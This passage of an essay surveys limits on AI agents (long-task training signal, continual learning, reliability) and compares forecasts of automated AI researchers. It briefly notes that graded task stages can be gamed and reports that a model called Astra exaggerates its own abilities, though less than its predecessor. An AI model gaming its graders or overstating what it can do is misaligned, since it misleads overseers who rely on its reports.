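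He also cites a study he paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, which answers the worry that every advance needs a new kind of specialist. The study doesn't show that a small model's better score will carry over to a large one, and somebody still has to decide which large runs are worth paying for.

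### Long tasks and the training signal

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gets little information from long tasks for the computing power they use, which is a reason to expect slower progress.

A run scored as a pass or a fail answers a single yes-or-no question. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information in the score, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

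A pass-or-fail score carries 1 bit of information at a 50% success rate and only 0.08 bits at 1%. Suppose a short run takes 100,000 tokens and a long one takes 10 million. Each score carries at most 1 bit, so the maximum information per token is a hundred times lower for the long run. If the computing power needed for a run grows in proportion to the length of the task, and time horizons double every four months, a company needs eight times as much computing power each year to grade the same number of runs at the limit of its model's ability.

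The best reply is to grade the stages of a run as well as its outcome. In The Transcript Desk's interview, Pachocki says that long tasks depend on models learning to recognise whether they are making progress. A run with 50 graded stages could yield up to 50 bits of information. But stages are easier to game than results, as Surge AI found with its office tasks.

A little information can also improve a model a lot if it nearly has the skill already, as with the 1,700 tasks that improved Kimi K2.7 Code. This helps with coding because the original training text is full of examples. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* finds that much effort to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked work doesn't yet seem to be producing large gains.

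Ord's argument therefore points to rising costs, and the trend so far suggests that companies have been able to pay them. These costs should matter most for projects that take weeks and have no intermediate stage anyone can grade.

### Learning that lasts

An employee usually does a job better after six months than on the first day. An agent's parameters don't change as it works, so it starts the next job with only its training and any notes it can find. Researchers call the missing ability to learn on the job continual learning.

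Suppose a new employee gets half of her jobs right at first and halves her errors every two months. An agent that gets 75% right does better than her for the first two months. By the sixth month, she gets 94% right and the agent still gets 75%. A new model might raise the agent's rate, but it won't contain any information about her office.

Patel has argued for a year and a half that this lack of basic learning ability holds agents back. His example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Pathways AI describes the current substitute for learning as ever more text files, which a harness puts into the context at the right moment. It calls the result "janky" because Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant facts about the user.

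Pachocki disagrees that anything is missing from the current approach. He told The Transcript Desk's interviewer that models have been able to learn from their context since GPT-3, and that reinforcement learning teaches them to do it more efficiently. On this view, continual learning will come from better use of context.

The evidence from 2026 supports him on memory within a job. ARC-AGI-3 rewards agents that learn a game as they play it, and Astra did so once it could keep its reasoning. @IT's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」発表 Codexのコーディングは前世代からどれだけ進化？* (2026) reports that Codex had been losing details through repeated summaries, such as why an earlier fix failed. Codex can now carry detailed notes from one context window to the next and search the old windows.

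Memory across months of jobs is harder. Pathways AI's ideal agent would remember a task from 200 days ago and what went wrong in it. An agent that reads and writes a million tokens a day would accumulate 200 million tokens in that time, far too many to reread. It would have to search them, and would miss anything it didn't search for. It may also fail to act on its notes, as GLM-5 did in KellyBench.

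Patel thinks agents can automate AI research before they have lasting learning, because that research has good measures of success. He thinks the automated research will then produce models that do learn. He could be right if a researcher's experience is mostly knowledge that a company can write down. But if it is mostly a feel for which experiments work, agents will need lasting learning before they can take over the research.

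### The cost of each step in reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, argues that each further step in reliability may take as much work as the last. When asked in October 2025 what the bottlenecks for coding agents were, he answered, "Actually making it work," as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

Raising an agent's accuracy from 90% to 99% removes nine out of ten of its remaining errors, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. If each step takes a year, an agent that is right 90% of the time needs three years to reach 99.99%, though it may already look finished in a demonstration at the start.

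This is more compatible with the time-horizon trend than it sounds. When errors are independent, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. A horizon that doubles every four months grows tenfold in about 13 months, which is equivalent to one of Karpathy's steps, a tenfold cut in errors.

The same arithmetic gives the delay between agents being able to do a task and doing it dependably. On the constant-hazard curve, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon, so agents that finish a task half the time would finish it 99% of the time after about six doublings, or two years. On the flatter Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the delay is nearly three and a half years. It would be longer still on real research work, where Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success.

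Except for expensive training runs, research often doesn't need that much reliability, because a team can drop failed ideas with little loss and have a second model check the rest.

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed quickly. Twyman writes in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that new agents had greatly impressed Karpathy by December 2025, two months after the interview. But Karpathy's argument is consistent with agents impressing people long before they are dependable.

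### What the forecasts refer to

The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

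OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is less demanding. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system might still need a large human staff, so OpenAI could meet the target well before it could do without its researchers.

Two other forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in April and May 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about two milestones, and the later one also requires physical skills such as assembling a model car.

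| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI (a target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
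| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The group forecasts predate METR's study of Anthropic, which was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the study to estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They project SAR in July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line, and in mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own productivity. The project's full simulation, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-times estimate, gives February 2027.

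These methods give similar results partly because they use the same evidence, most of which comes from one company. The result was also very unlikely under the forecasters' own models. Even the most aggressive model gave it a less than 4% chance in August.

A surprise of that size could come from an error in the model or in the measurement. Suppose the speed-up had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After METR's report, the chance that it is real would be only 25%. Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong, though they couldn't firmly establish why. Zvi thinks people should have raised their estimates months earlier. If he's right, 4% was too low a starting point. He still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%.

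The project's record is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

### Definitions and real disagreements

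The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although similar numbers of people answered both questions. That gap gives a rough idea of how much a definition can matter.

Other gaps between forecasts reflect different beliefs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is to produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said over 50% and Erdil about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

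How much the definitions matter also depends on beliefs about transfer. If automated researchers can quickly supply whatever skills are missing, TED-AI soon follows SAR, and it makes little difference which one a forecaster means. If developers have to collect data and build training tasks for each occupation, the gap between them could last many years. A shortage of chips or of people to review results would also slow the work, even after agents had the skills.

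The AI Futures forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns and expects them to become common until companies share safety standards. If he is right, 2027 could pass without an automated researcher, and the forecast would remain untested.

### When each limit might go

Forecasters rarely date the limits one by one, so most of the dates have to come from what their milestones require.

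For slips, the benchmark trend suggests that agents will take about two years to become 99% reliable at work they now finish half the time. SAR in 2027 would need faster progress, or a system that catches mistakes before they spread. Progress may also be slower, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, according to a rough calculation from its success rates.

Lost state is the limit most likely to be overcome soon. Harnesses that keep more of an agent's work already exist, and Pachocki told The Transcript Desk that the harness shouldn't be a limitation for very long. The optimistic expectation of 2027 seems reasonable for stopping agents from losing facts within a single job, but getting them to act on what they have kept may take longer.

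It is harder to predict when agents will catch the errors they now miss. @IT reports OpenAI's finding that Astra exaggerates its own abilities a third as often as its predecessor. That should reduce false reports of finished work, but it won't help an agent that never thought of the school run. SAR in 2027 would require agents to catch most such errors in research, where missing one can waste an expensive run. If models from different companies keep overlooking the same things, people will still be checking important results in the 2030s.

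The sides disagree most about judgement. For SAR to arrive in 2027, agents would have to become about as good as good researchers at choosing experiments within a year or so. The February 2027 estimate usually assumes that agents already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the best score of 60% on TASTE or with the complaints of OpenAI's own staff. A straight-line extrapolation to late 2027 is more cautious, but nobody has directly measured the quantity it extrapolates. Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. If a view like Erdil's is right, SAR could easily take until the 2030s.

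Pachocki expects lasting learning to arrive gradually as models use their context better. It could also come soon after agents automate AI research, which Patel expects by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store, by next year, but he doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. An agent could master every new game in an afternoon and still forget how one company likes its accounts done. A clearer sign of lasting learning would be an agent's success rate at those accounts continuing to rise between one model release and the next.
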